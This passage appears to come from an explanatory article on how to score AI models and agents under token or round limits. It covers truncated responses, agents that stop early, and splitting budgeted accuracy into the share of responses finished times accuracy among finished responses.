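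If the model is not told the limit, the evaluator can record one long response and apply tighter limits to it afterwards, as with Hopper's tilt limit. This does not work for an agent that is told its budget and may plan around it, as in BABA-Bench, which shows the agent how many actions remain. *EmailBench* (2026) reports how many successful runs had finished by each iteration but warns that these counts do not predict results under a lower limit.

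Testing a range of limits also reveals little about agents that stop too soon. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents build a software library from a written description, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores rose as the limit increased from 50 to 200 rounds and then levelled off. The round limit is therefore not the main cause of the remaining failures, but the agent may still have stopped too soon, because an agent that ends its own run never uses the extra rounds.

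### When the user has a budget too

One could object that accuracy should count a cut-off as a real failure, because a deployed system also has a limit on time or money. A customer who gets no answer does not care whether the model would have found it with another thousand tokens.

Counting cut-off responses as wrong is right for someone choosing a system to use under that token limit, but it does not show a developer what to fix. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 62.4% accuracy with about 8,000 tokens but 31.9% with 2,048, where 93.3% of its responses hit the limit. Versions trained to reason more briefly used about 2,000 tokens and scored 61.0% and 62.3%. Shortening the reasoning recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so the original model's low score under the tight limit came mostly from the length of its reasoning.

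Guedes de Souza and Panisson regard both kinds of accuracy as legitimate, and an evaluator can report them together. If responses without a final answer count as failures, Jiang and colleagues' framework gives

accuracy within the budget = share of responses finished × accuracy among finished responses

Users can judge what to expect by looking at the product, and developers can use the two factors to find where the failures come from. Accuracy among finished responses has survivor bias, so it is not an estimate of what the model would score without a limit. To estimate that score, the evaluator needs a run with a limit high enough that few responses reach it. For agents, Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting the score with the share of the budget used and the gain per unit of working time, and stating whether the software lets an agent stop early.
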